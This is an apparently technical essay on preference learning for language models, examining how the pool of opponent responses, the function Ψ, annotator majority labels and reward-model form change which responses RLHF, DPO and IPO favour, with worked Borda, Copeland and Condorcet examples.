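Suppose the strong model writes R, G and B in 30, 10 and 60 per cent of cases, and the weak model in 10, 40 and 50 per cent. The strong-to-weak ratios are 3, 0.25 and 1.2, so R gets the highest reward, although both models write B most often and a majority of annotators prefer it. If only the rejected responses change, and now come from a weak model that writes R, G and B in 30, 50 and 20 per cent of cases, the ratios become 1, 0.2 and 3, and B gets the highest reward.

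Real datasets usually have one pair per prompt, so a model can't learn these ratios response by response. It learns traits that distinguish the two models that wrote the responses across many prompts. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) prove that knowing only whether a response has a given trait lets you guess whether it was chosen or rejected with accuracy ½ + ½ · |p_s − p_w|, where p_s and p_w are the shares of the strong and weak models' responses with that trait. If the strong model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the weak one in 30%, the accuracy is 75%, however large the dataset. They also trained a classifier to tell chosen from rejected responses to maths problems using only formatting, such as bold type and hash signs. It scored 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another on a measure where guessing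 gives 50%.

Filters change these differences. Olmo 3's developers removed chosen responses with problems such as signs of another model's identity, but left the rejected responses unfiltered. Training then pushes the model away from any features that remain only in the rejected responses. For chat data, they also dropped pairs in which the two responses differed in length by more than 100 tokens (words or word fragments). Before this length filter, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the strong-against-weak pairs. The resulting model did worse on maths benchmarks, but the developers almost uniformly preferred its shorter answers when they tried it themselves.

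### Changing only the rejected responses

Geng and colleagues isolated the effect of the rejected response by counting bold section headings. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 headings per response. They trained it with DPO on chosen responses that had three headings. When the rejected responses also had three, the trained model wrote 6.1 per response. When the rejected responses had two, it wrote 81.1 and turned nearly every word into a heading. In that case the chosen response always had more headings than the rejected one, and nothing in the training data indicated an upper limit.

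In their larger experiment, Geng and colleagues tested all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. When the 72B model wrote the chosen responses, rejected responses from the 14B or 32B model left the Tülu model worse than before training, but those from smaller models did not. Across the pairings, performance rose as the gap between the two models' average GPT-4o scores widened to about 0.55 on the five-point scale, then levelled off. The researchers suspect that the two harmful pairings taught the Tülu model to avoid good behaviour, since even the rejected responses were much better than its own.

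Olmo 3 reports a smaller effect. Updating an UltraFeedback-style pipeline with better response models and a newer judge left the average score level, at 55.4 compared with 55.5 for the older data. The developers suspected that the responses had become too uniformly good. Including weak models in every set raised the average to 56.3, and rejecting the worst response in each set, a step that changed only the rejected side, raised it to 57.4.

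The correctness of the compared answers matters less than one might expect. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8B reasoning model on answers that a single smaller model had written to 3,500 maths problems. When the chosen answers were correct, replacing correct rejected answers with incorrect ones raised the score on science and technical questions only from 56.7 to 57.3. Even pairs that favoured an incorrect answer over a correct one improved the model's maths, so part of the gain did not depend on which answer was right. In another experiment, using progressively stronger models for the chosen responses while keeping the same weak model for the rejected ones raised science and coding scores but barely changed maths scores.

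### One pair of models or many

Curci and colleagues kept the prompts from an existing preference dataset but replaced its responses with ones from a single pair of models, one strong and one weak. A 1B model gained 4.8 points on average from the original data, in which an AI judge labelled responses from many models. It lost 0.14 points when trained on single-pair data, averaged over several choices of pair. Because the two datasets differ in both the number of response models and the labelling method, the researchers also tested responses from nine models without a judge. Compared with single pairs, this raised the average gain for three of the four models they trained, for example from 0.82 to 2.00 points for Gemma 2 2B. It did not help Mistral 7B, and the results remained well below those from the judged data. The labelling rule still differed slightly from the single-pair one, because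 the researchers ranked the nine models by benchmark results rather than by size, which is a poor guide to quality across model families.

Other evidence suggests that the judge matters less. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their single-pair data, the average score fell only from 63.4 to 62.9. In the Olmo 3 experiments, training on single-pair data gave a score of 57.6, training on judged data gave 57.4, and training on both gave 60.4. A single pair can evidently work well, but how well seems to depend on the models and prompts in ways that aren't clear from these experiments.

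### Responses from the model in training

Developers can also have the model in training write both responses. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier methods that do this in rounds. The current model writes several responses to each prompt, a preference model scores each one against the others, and training continues on that batch. The updated model then writes the next batch. The pool μ is therefore the policy at the start of the round, and the responses become off-policy as training on the batch proceeds.

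Refreshing the pool can change which response ranks first. Suppose a model writes R, G and B equally often in Example 1. Training with τ = 1 then moves the policy to 51% R, 11% G and 38% B, as shown in the previous section. If this new policy supplies the next pool, B has a Borda score of 0.56 and R has 0.52, so the second round favours B.

Reinforcement learning can sample new comparison responses at every step. Umer and colleagues sample eight responses per prompt from the current policy and score each by its average result against the other seven. The result is similar to a Borda score but not the same, because they average preference scores before converting them to probabilities and rescale several components separately. A baseline method in *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) is closer to a Borda score, since it uses each response's win rate within its group as the reward.

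*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ranks each group of responses by their comparison results and gives them evenly spaced rewards from 1 to 0. A group of excellent responses therefore gets the same set of rewards as a group of poor ones. The researchers trained a travel-planning model with groups of eight, using an AI judge that saw each pair in both orders, and varied only how they arranged the comparisons. The win rates below come from a separate test against fixed reference plans. The model scored 16.4% on this test before reinforcement learning.

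| Opponents within the group | Comparisons | Final win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One anchor, which the model writes by always taking the likeliest next token | 7 | 27.8% |
| Responses with the same record so far (Swiss system) | 12 | 28.3% |
| Knockout with elimination after two losses | 14 | 30.2% |
| Comparison with the anchor, then a seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every other response | 28 | 32.9% |

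Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences to how accurately each arrangement ranks the group. A single anchor separates similar responses poorly, and a random draw can eliminate a good response early. If the judge's preferences never form cycles, all five arrangements estimate roughly the same order, so accuracy is enough to explain the differences. If they do form cycles, the arrangements could also be estimating different orders, and final win rates cannot show whether they are.

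An AI judge in reinforcement learning can score each response on its own, without a pool of opponent responses. For open-ended chat, Olmo 3 used Qwen3 32B this way, with scores from 0 to 1.

### Faster learning or a different target

Some choices of pairs affect only how quickly a model learns. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated 100 items, each with one true value that determined its chances in every comparison. A method that favoured pairs with uncertain outcomes needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons, while Bradley–Terry fitting on random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do better. Both methods had the same target, because an item with a higher true value does better against every opponent.

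The same method can change the target when annotators disagree. In Example 1, the outcome of R against G is certain, so a method that avoids predictable pairs would drop that pair and compare R and G only with B. This puts B first instead of R, as in the earlier example of correlated pairs.

Benchmark averages can hide a change of this kind. When Olmo 3's developers updated their judged pipeline, the average barely changed, but the score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.2 to 47.5 and the score on a set of hard reasoning problems fell from 55.6 to 51.2. AlpacaEval 2 uses an AI judge to compare a model's chat answers with those of a fixed model. The new data came from both new responses and a new judge, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

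### What the reports disclose

Cui and colleagues list all 17 response models and the rule for drawing them. *Olmo 3* names both models used for each kind of strong-against-weak pair, including some multi-turn conversations that pair GPT-4o with GPT-3.5. Its description of the judged pairs includes the judge, GPT-4.1, and the selection rule, but not the response models. In *ArenaRL*, the policy, which started as Qwen3-8B-Base, generates the responses it is compared against in training. Its benchmark win rates, however, depend on reference plans from "high-performing closed-source models" that the benchmark description does not name.

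Reconstructing μ requires, in addition to a list of models, the share of each model's responses that survive filtering and how often those responses are chosen or rejected. When developers release the pairs with their sources, as with UltraFeedback, others can count these shares.

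## Maximising the win rate against a fixed opponent

In reward fitting, the opponents affect training only through the pairs in the dataset. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed an objective that states the opponent pool explicitly. It looks for the policy π that maximises

P(π ≻ μ) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

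The first term is the policy's win rate against a pool μ that stays the same throughout training. The second is the penalty used in RLHF. This objective, identity preference optimisation (IPO), belongs to a family called ΨPO, whose members apply a function Ψ to each preference probability before averaging. In IPO, Ψ is the identity function, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### The optimal policy

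The objective is a sum over responses:

Σ π(y) · [P(y ≻ μ) − τ · log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

Now define a policy

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ μ)/τ) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives P(y ≻ μ) = τ · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ · log Z. Substituting this into the sum turns the objective into

τ · log Z − τ · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. Training multiplies each response's probability under π_ref by exp(P(y ≻ μ)/τ), then rescales the results to sum to one. A response with zero probability under π_ref therefore keeps a probability of zero.

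P(y ≻ μ) is the Borda score of y against μ. IPO therefore favours responses in the same order as an unrestricted reward model fitted to independent pairs from μ, but the gaps between their scores differ. In Example 1 with a uniform pool, R leads B by 0.067 in win rate and by 0.31 in fitted reward. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, IPO gives R 65% of the probability, while RLHF gives it about 95%. The same τ is a stronger penalty in IPO because win rates must lie between 0 and 1.

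### One best response, even in a cycle

Without the penalty, the objective is Σ π(y) · P(y ≻ μ), which is linear in the policy. It averages fixed win rates, weighted by the policy's probabilities. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so the optimal policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest win rate, unless several tie. A Condorcet cycle does not change this, because the sum includes only each response's win rate against μ.

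In Example 2, each choice of a single opponent produces a different optimum. The reference policy below is uniform.

| Opponent | Win rates of X, Y, Z | Optimal policy at τ = 0.1 | Optimum without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50, 0.30, 0.55 | 0.36, 0.05, 0.59 | Z |
| Y | 0.70, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | X |
| Z | 0.45, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.14, 0.63, 0.23 | Y |

A developer who trains against X without a penalty gets a model that always answers Z, but 60% of annotators prefer Y to Z. Training against Z then gives Y, which loses to X by 70 to 30. Training against Y leads back to X. Methods that update the opponent during training have to handle this cycle.

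A small change in a mixed pool can also switch the optimum. If μ is six parts X to one part Y, X and Z tie at 0.529. The unpenalised optimum is Z if the pool contains slightly less Y, and X if it contains slightly more. At the tie, every mixture of X and Z is optimal. Even a tiny penalty leaves only one optimum, in which X and Z keep the ratio they had in π_ref because the formula multiplies both starting probabilities by the same factor.

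With the penalty, the policy changes gradually as the pool changes, because log π*(y) is linear in μ apart from the normalising constant. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) uses this property to bound how far apart the optimal replies to two opponents can be.

In Example 1, without a penalty, the optimal response is R against G and B against either R or B. Training against a single response uses only one column of the preference table, so R and G tie when B is the opponent, as they did for the reward model whose training pairs all included B. At τ = 0.1, R and G each get 21% of the probability.

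### Learning the policy from pairs

IPO does not need a separate estimate of each win rate. For a pair of responses, let h be log(π/π_ref) for the chosen response minus log(π/π_ref) for the rejected one. The training loss is

(h − 1/(2τ))²

Each label therefore sets a target gap of 1/(2τ) in favour of the winner. If a share p of annotators prefer y to y′, the average target gap is p/(2τ) − (1 − p)/(2τ), or (p − 0.5)/τ. When developers draw both responses independently from μ, the best fit sets log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) to the average of these gaps over y's opponents, up to a constant. That average is (P(y ≻ μ) − 0.5)/τ, and the rescaling removes the 0.5, which gives π*.

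So the opponent pool is again whatever distribution supplied the training pairs. A developer who wants B as the only opponent can pair every other response with B. In Example 1, the loss is then minimised when R and G are each 0.1/τ below B, which matches the formula for π* exactly.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the solution is unique if μ and π_ref cover the same responses. If π_ref can write a response that never appears in the pairs, the loss does not constrain that response's probability, and infinitely many policies achieve the minimum.

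### Penalty anchor and opponent

Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, distinguishes the penalty's anchor (the reference) from the opponent (the challenger). *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) likewise specifies π_ref and μ independently. Example 2 shows the effect of each, and the table varies them one at a time, with τ = 0.1.

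| Reference policy (X, Y, Z) | Opponent | Optimal policy (X, Y, Z) | Limit as τ approaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | X | 0.36, 0.05, 0.59 | Z |
| Uniform | Z | 0.14, 0.63, 0.23 | Y |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | X | 0.82, 0.01, 0.17 | Z |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Z | 0.57, 0.32, 0.12 | Y |

The reference policy has a large effect at this penalty strength. In the third row, X remains the most likely response even though Z has a higher win rate, and Z overtakes X only when τ falls below about 0.024. But the limit as τ approaches zero depends only on the opponent, as long as the reference policy gives every response some probability.

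Resetting the reference also leaves the limit unchanged. Suppose a developer trains in rounds, using the latest policy as the new π_ref each time but keeping the same opponent μ. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(P(y ≻ μ)/τ), so ten rounds at τ = 1 give the same policy as one round at τ = 0.1.

If the starting model is also the opponent, changing it also changes the training target. In Example 2, X has the highest win rate, at 0.55, when the starting model is uniform. When the starting model writes X 80% of the time and the other two responses 10% each, Z has the highest win rate, at 0.53 against 0.515 for X. If the penalty is weak enough, training therefore moves a model that usually writes X away from it.

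Best-of-N sampling uses the reference model both as the source of responses and as the opponent. It draws N responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang et al., 2026) expresses the resulting policy as the reference policy times a factor that depends only on how a response's score ranks among the reference model's own samples. When N is 2 and exact duplicates are rare, the factor is about twice the share of the reference model's samples that score lower. That share is the response's win rate against the reference model, as judged by the scoring function.

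Vojnović's main results concern several models that train at the same time, each on its own annotators' preferences, while observing each other's policies. This could happen when institutions cannot pool their data. Each model's reference and challenger can stay fixed or be an average of the policies it observes.

| | Fixed challenger | Averaged challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | Each model follows its own preferences | Models generally settle on different policies |
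| Averaged reference | All models move to the response with the highest weighted total reward | The collective policy, averaged over time, approximates a maximal lottery |

The weights in the bottom row reflect how much attention a model receives from the others and how weak its penalty is. Vojnović concludes that the reference determines whether the network has one collective rule, and the challenger determines whether that rule uses the size of the rewards (if the challenger is fixed) or only the comparison probabilities (if it is averaged). With a single model there are no other policies to average, so the rules differ only in the choice of challenger.

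Weighted rewards and comparisons can favour different responses, as an example with three models shows. One model has a quarter of the total influence and rates response y₀ six reward points above y₁. The other two share the remaining three quarters and rate y₁ one point above y₀. On weighted rewards, y₀ wins by 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 to 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. In comparisons, the first model can prefer y₀ at most 100% of the time, which is 0.5 above an even split, so it contributes at most 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The other two prefer y₁ in 73% of comparisons, which is 0.23 above an even split, so they contribute 0.75 × 0.23 = 0.17 and y₁ wins.

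I think this example depends more on the use of raw rewards than on the fixed challenger. Vojnović defines quality against a fixed challenger as a win rate, but the theorem allows any rewards, and the example uses unbounded ones. If the three models score responses by their win rates against a fixed opponent, as in IPO, y₁ wins whichever opponent they use. A fixed challenger does guarantee a scoring rule, in which every response gets a number and the highest total wins.

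### What the function Ψ changes

The general ΨPO objective replaces the win rate with the average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) over the pool, where Ψ is any non-decreasing function. Its optimal policy has the same form, with this average in place of P(y ≻ μ).

If Ψ is the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), and the Bradley–Terry model holds, each term equals r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over opponents gives r(y) minus a constant. Only the constant depends on the opponent, and it does not affect the optimal policy. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that ΨPO, RLHF and DPO have the same optimum in this case.

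ΨPO no longer matches RLHF when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. In Example 1, everyone prefers R to G, so the log-odds are infinite. The ΨPO formula then gives R all the probability if the pool contains any G, however strong the penalty. RLHF favours R only if G makes up more than a fifth of the pool.

Log-odds also stretch the scale near certainty. An increase in preference probability from 0.98 to 0.987 counts as much as one from 0.5 to 0.6. This matters in small datasets, because a pair that 80% of annotators would judge the same way will look unanimous about half the time if only three of them label it. With one label per pair, every preference looks unanimous. For two responses with a unanimous preference and a uniform reference policy, DPO gives the winner all the probability at any τ, whereas IPO gives it 62% at τ = 1 if the pool is also uniform.

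In toy simulations with three responses and one recorded comparison for each pair, the penalty failed to keep DPO close to the reference policy at any strength tested, while IPO stayed close when the penalty was strong. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues explain that RLHF tends to suffer less in practice because its reward model usually stops well short of the extreme rewards that would fit such data perfectly.

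Ψ can change which response is best as well as how strongly training favours it. *InSPO* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2025) compares two responses against a pool of two opponents. The first response wins 90% of comparisons with one opponent and 20% with the other. The second wins 56% against each.

| Pool | Ψ | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half and half | Identity | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Half and half | Log-odds | 0.41 | 0.24 |
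| 90% first opponent | Identity | 0.83 | 0.56 |

Log-odds favour the lopsided result, and so does a pool dominated by the opponent that the first response beats. If the pool contains just one response, no strictly increasing Ψ changes the order, because a higher preference probability always gives a higher score. Ψ affects the order only by changing how much a win against one opponent counts relative to a loss to another. A step function that is 0 below one half and 1 above it ignores margins and gives the Copeland score.

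### The case for win rate

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue that win rate is the only measure of a model that preference data can support without further assumptions. They require the measure to meet two conditions. First, for a given prompt and pair of responses, it must increase with the probability that people prefer the model's response to the opponent's. Second, the score of a mixture of two models, say 70% one and 30% the other, must be the same mixture of their scores. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

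They prove that the only measures satisfying both conditions are averages of h(P(y ≻ y′)), where h is strictly increasing and plays the same role as Ψ. A reward model's accuracy on a fixed dataset fails the second condition because it can depend heavily on responses that the policy almost never writes. The DPO loss also fails, since it can improve while the win rate falls if training moves probability to bad responses outside the dataset.

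The proof determines the form of the measure but not h or the opponent. Zhang and Ranganath note that different choices of these generally give different optimal policies unless the Bradley–Terry model holds. The mixture condition makes the measure linear, which is why a single response is optimal. Anyone who thinks a varied policy can be better than each of its parts, perhaps because users differ, therefore has reason to reject the condition.

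In their experiments, the choice of h mattered less than how well training minimised the loss. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two datasets with three versions of h, four penalty strengths and three ways of estimating preferences, and measured win rates against the starting model. No version of h was best in every setting. In theory, a weaker penalty (smaller τ) should raise the win rate, but in one series the win rate went from 69% at τ = 1 to 49% at 0.1, 42% at 0.01 and back to 69% at 0.001. The final training loss predicted the win rate better than any of the design choices did. Since every run used the starting model as the opponent, the experiments give little evidence about how much the opponent matters.

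### Should the optimum depend on the opponent?

Li and colleagues regard the dependence on Ψ and π_ref as a defect because they think an optimal policy should reflect what people prefer and should not change with the starting model or mathematical transformation. Their version of the objective has no penalty and uses π_ref as the opponent, so part of their objection no longer applies if the developer chooses μ separately. The unpenalised optimum then still depends on μ but no longer on π_ref.

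The proposed alternative is a policy that sees the opposing response before it answers. It picks the response most likely to be preferred over that one, and this choice does not depend on Ψ or on the distribution of opponents. In Example 2, this policy wins 62% of comparisons against a uniform pool of opponents, while the best single response, X, wins 55%.

This policy avoids the choice of opponent, but it applies to a different problem, in which the model sees an opposing response along with the prompt. InSPO shows the model the other response in each pair during training and omits it at deployment, because users send only a prompt. The theory is that the model will retain what it learned from the comparison. The invariance theorem does not cover the model once the other response is omitted.

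The benchmark results partially test invariance to Ψ, because IPO and DPO correspond to setting Ψ to the identity and the log-odds. If InSPO removed the dependence on Ψ, the gap between the two should shrink. On AlpacaEval 2, after an adjustment for length, InSPO reduced DPO's lead over IPO from 6.5 points to 1.1 for a Mistral model and from 4.7 to 2.6 for a Llama model. On Arena-Hard, which also reports win rates, the lead grew from 0.1 points to 5.4 for the Mistral model and from 2.1 to 2.5 for the Llama model. Most scores rose with InSPO, so showing the model both responses seems to help training, but the results still depend on the loss function.

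## Majority labels, Copeland scores and Condorcet winners

So far, each label has been one annotator's choice. Developers can also ask several annotators about the same pair and keep only the majority's choice, so a 60 to 40 split is recorded simply as a win. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployments do this and treat the disagreement as noise. The fitted rewards then rank responses by Copeland score instead of Borda score.

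### From Borda to Copeland

Let m(y, z) be the majority label. It is 1 if more than half of the annotators prefer y to z, 0 if fewer than half do, and 0.5 for a tie or a self-comparison. The proof for the Borda score works for any numbers that add up to 1 across the two orders of a pair, so m can replace P:

Σ μ(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ μ(z) · m(y, z)

The right side is the share of the pool that y beats by majority, with y's own share counted at half. This is the pool-weighted Copeland score, and the fitted rewards rank responses by it. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove this ranking result for the case where every pair has equal weight and the score is the number of majority wins.

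In Example 1, B beats both R and G, and R beats G. With an equal pool, the Copeland scores are 0.83 for B, 0.5 for R and 0.17 for G, so B has the highest reward. R ranks first under individual labels, but under majority labels its unanimous win over G counts the same as each of B's narrow wins.

In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) describe reward-model training in general as similar to finding Copeland winners. This is right for training on majority labels but not on individual ones. The two kinds of label produce the same ranking if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, because a response with a higher true reward then wins the majority vote against any response with a lower one.

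### Where the pool stops mattering

Suppose a pool contains a Condorcet winner c. It beats every other response and gets half credit against itself, so its score is 1 − 0.5μ(c). Any other response y loses to c and also gets half credit against itself, so its score is at most 1 − μ(c) − 0.5μ(y). The winner therefore leads y by at least 0.5μ(c) + 0.5μ(y), which is positive whatever the shares.

With majority labels, B leads R in Example 1 by 0.5r + 0.5b, where r and b are the shares of R and B. Four copies of G were enough to keep R first under individual labels, but with majority labels B still leads R by 0.17 in the same pool.

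A cycle gives the pool its influence back. Let x, y and z be the pool shares of X, Y and Z in Example 2. The scores are:

- X: 0.5x + y
- Y: 0.5y + z
- Z: 0.5z + x

If X, Y and Z make up equal shares of the pool, all three tie at 0.5. Otherwise, each response scores higher when the response it beats makes up more of the pool. X ranks first when Y makes up more than a third of the pool and Z less than a third, and the same pattern holds for the other two. If X makes up half of the pool and the others a quarter each, Z ranks first.

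Individual labels are less sensitive in this example. With them, X ranks first whenever Y makes up more than a seventh of the pool and Z less than four sevenths. If every division of the pool is equally likely, X ranks first 65% of the time with individual labels and 33% with majority labels. The results differ because X beats Y by the widest of the three margins, and majority labels don't record margins. Swamy and colleagues point out that ties for the highest Copeland score are common, so the rule often needs a tie-breaker. One option is to randomise, as a maximal lottery does.

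### Rewards without a finite optimum

The reward of a response that never loses grows without limit. With majority labels, this happens to B in Example 1, and R's lead over G grows in the same way. When majority labels contain no cycle, some ranking agrees with every label, and doubling any rewards in that order improves the fit. Such labels are called perfectly separable, and the Bradley–Terry loss has no finite optimum for them. The loss does have a finite optimum in Example 2, and with an equal pool that optimum gives all three responses the same reward.

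This problem affects exactly the cases in which the Copeland result looks most useful, because a Condorcet winner never loses. Xiao and colleagues' proof sets the derivatives of the loss to zero, so it needs the usual penalty on large rewards to cover these cases. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) instead accepts any ranking that comes from rewards arbitrarily close to optimal.

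If the penalty is (λ/2) · Σ μ(y) · r(y)², λ sets the size of the rewards. In Example 1 with an equal pool, B's lead over R is 2.6 at λ = 0.01 and 4.3 at λ = 0.001. If the reference policy is uniform and τ = 1, the trained policy gives B 92% of the probability at λ = 0.01 and 99% at λ = 0.001. Developers choose λ for numerical stability, but it also determines how strongly the model favours the majority's choice. IPO avoids this because its loss sets a finite target gap for every label.

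As λ approaches zero, the Condorcet winner also ranks first when the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, provided the data compare it with every other response. The gap between its reward and that of each response it is compared with grows, however rare the comparison. If the data pair B with G and R with G, but never B with R, the labels give no basis for ranking B above R.

### When ordinary RLHF finds the Condorcet winner

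Xiao and colleagues set out to explain why RLHF works well in practice even though Borda can pass over a Condorcet winner. Their explanation depends on how developers collect labels. They assume that:

- annotators compare every pair of responses to the prompt
- exactly one annotator judges each pair, though different pairs can have different annotators
- the recorded choices may form cycles, even within one annotator's judgments
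- the reward model is unrestricted

When each pair has only one label, the recorded preference is 0 or 1 and the majority label is that same label. Ordinary reward fitting and fitting to majority labels are then the same procedure, and a response that wins all its recorded comparisons gets the highest reward. If the recorded choices form a complete ranking, the rewards reproduce it.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) states the condition only as a single evaluator per comparison, but it also matters that every pair is compared. Xiao and colleagues have in mind data like InstructGPT's, where annotators ranked four to nine responses to a prompt and so compared every pair. A dataset with two responses per prompt meets the condition trivially because there is only one pair, and the "Condorcet winner" is whichever response one person picked.

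The theorem concerns the winner under the recorded labels, which can differ from the winner in the population. Suppose we independently draw an annotator for each of the three pairs in Example 1. R always beats G, and B has a 60% chance of beating each of the other two.

| Recorded result | Probability |
|---|---|
| R wins both its comparisons | 40% |
| B wins both its comparisons | 36% |
| The labels form a cycle | 24% |

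R is the recorded Condorcet winner more often than B, the population's Condorcet winner. Almost a quarter of the time, the labels form a cycle, even though the population's preferences contain none. If one annotator judges all three pairs, B wins 60% of the time and R wins 40%.

In practice, a reward model also learns from many similar prompts at once. When it treats the responses to those prompts as alike, it averages single labels from many people, which restores the 60 to 40 split and the Borda score. So the theorem guarantees that a flexible model fits the labels on one prompt, but not that it matches the majority's preferences. Xiao and colleagues call the result "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of hiring a second annotator. They recommend majority labels for developers who collect several judgments per pair.

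### Panel size and lost margins

Developers usually ask a panel of three or five people about a pair, and the panel's majority can differ from the whole population's. If new panels judge the same pairs many times, the reward model learns the probability that a panel's majority prefers one response, which lies between the original preference probability and 0 or 1.

In Example 1, a panel prefers B to R with probability p and B to G with the same probability, and every panel prefers R to G. If G's share of the pool is g, R's lead over B is 0.5g − (p − 0.5), so R ranks first when g exceeds 2p − 1.

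| Annotators per panel | p | R ranks first if G's share exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.65 | 30% |
| 5 | 0.68 | 37% |
| 25 | 0.85 | 69% |

With an equal pool, panels of one or three annotators rank R first, and panels of five rank B first. A larger annotation budget that allows larger panels can therefore gradually move the training target from Borda towards Copeland, even if nobody intended the change.

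Majority labels are also the same for a 51 to 49 split as for a 99 to 1 split. Suppose 51 of 100 annotators rank B, R, G and the other 49 rank R, G, B. The majority labels match those of Example 1, so B ranks first under every pool that contains all three responses, even though almost half of the annotators rank it last. If two people change sides, R becomes the Condorcet winner. Individual labels would show that B and R are nearly even, and R would rank first unless G made up less than 2% of the pool. The majority vote of a five-person panel would match the true majority between B and R only 52% of the time.

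Discarding the margin is reasonable if annotators share a standard and disagree only through carelessness. If they want different things, the margin shows how many people the majority label leaves dissatisfied.

### The Smith set

Liu and colleagues prove that, if no pair is tied, a population without a Condorcet winner must have a Condorcet cycle. The converse is false, because a population can have both. If a majority preferred a fourth response to each of X, Y and Z in Example 2, that response would be the Condorcet winner, and X, Y and Z would still form a cycle.

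The usual fallback is the Smith set. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the smallest nonempty set of responses whose members all beat every response outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, the set contains only that response. In Example 2, it contains X, Y and Z. Adding a response that loses to all three would leave the set unchanged. A training method is Smith consistent if it produces only responses from this set.

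With majority labels, every member of the Smith set scores higher than every outsider. A member beats all the outsiders and gets half credit against itself, so its score exceeds the outsiders' total share of the pool. An outsider loses to every member and gets only half credit against itself, so its score is below that total. Outsiders don't affect the order within the set, because every member beats all of them. With individual labels, an outsider can come first. In Example 1, the Smith set contains only B, but an equal pool ranks R first. Shi and colleagues report that ordinary RLHF is Smith consistent only if preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model.

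The Smith set can be too large to help much. For example, suppose three annotators rank four responses D, E, F, H; E, F, H, D; and F, H, D, E. Majorities prefer D to E, E to F, F to H and H to D, so the Smith set contains all four, even though all three annotators prefer F to H. F has a higher Copeland score than H because it beats H and everything H beats.

### Unanimity in linear reward models

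Xiao and colleagues show that when every annotator ranks all the responses, training an unrestricted reward model on majority labels satisfies four requirements. The first is unanimity. The second and third are that the highest reward goes to any response that more than half of the annotators rank first, and to any Condorcet winner. The fourth, pairwise majority consistency, is that the rewards reproduce the majority preferences if those form a ranking.

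These guarantees can fail when responses share parameters. Ge and colleagues study the simplest such case, in which each response has a list of numerical features and its reward is a weighted sum of them. They also assume that each annotator's ranking comes from some set of weights, so the model could reproduce any single annotator's ranking, which it could not do in the earlier example with rewards based on length. Even so, they prove that fitting the weights with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with any of a broad class of convex losses, can violate both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency.

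Their counterexample has six responses, but *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) notes that four are enough. In the version below, L′ is a near-copy of L.

| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 2 | 1 | 0.868 |
| K | 1 | 1 | 0.531 |
| L | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L′ | −0.01 | 0.005 | −0.002 |

Two thirds of the annotators give the features weights of 1 and 3, so they rank the responses J, K, L′, L. The other third give the features weights of −1 and 0, so they rank the responses L′, L, K, J. Everyone prefers L′ to L. But when every pair is equally common, the fitted weights are about 0.34 and 0.19, which put L′ below L. Weights of 1 and 3 would have matched the majority's ranking exactly.

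L′ and L have such similar features that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss. Training therefore fits the two weights to the five disputed pairs, whose features differ much more. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to spending a limited budget. Disagreement limits the size of the weights by penalising large reward gaps, and pairs that are common or have very different features have the most influence over how the model uses those weights.

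The reversed gap here is only 0.002, which would barely affect a trained policy. Proofs built on near-copies show that unanimity can fail, but they are weak evidence that the failure does serious harm. Unanimous preferences are also rare when many people judge each pair. Hollender and Kraiczy think the failure matters more when the "annotators" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because a response can then easily be better on every principle and still get a lower reward.

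Their proofs also cover rewards that are polynomials of any fixed degree. Unanimity can also fail for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters, and they conjecture that it can fail for fixed-size transformers with bounded parameters.

### Leximax Copeland and later remedies

Ge and colleagues prove that fitting a linear model to majority labels restores pairwise majority consistency whenever some set of weights can produce the majority ranking. But no linear method that uses only majority verdicts can guarantee a ranking that respects unanimous preferences. Sometimes no weights reproduce all the verdicts, so the model must contradict at least one. Unanimous preferences and bare majorities get the same label, so the method can't distinguish them and may contradict a unanimous one.

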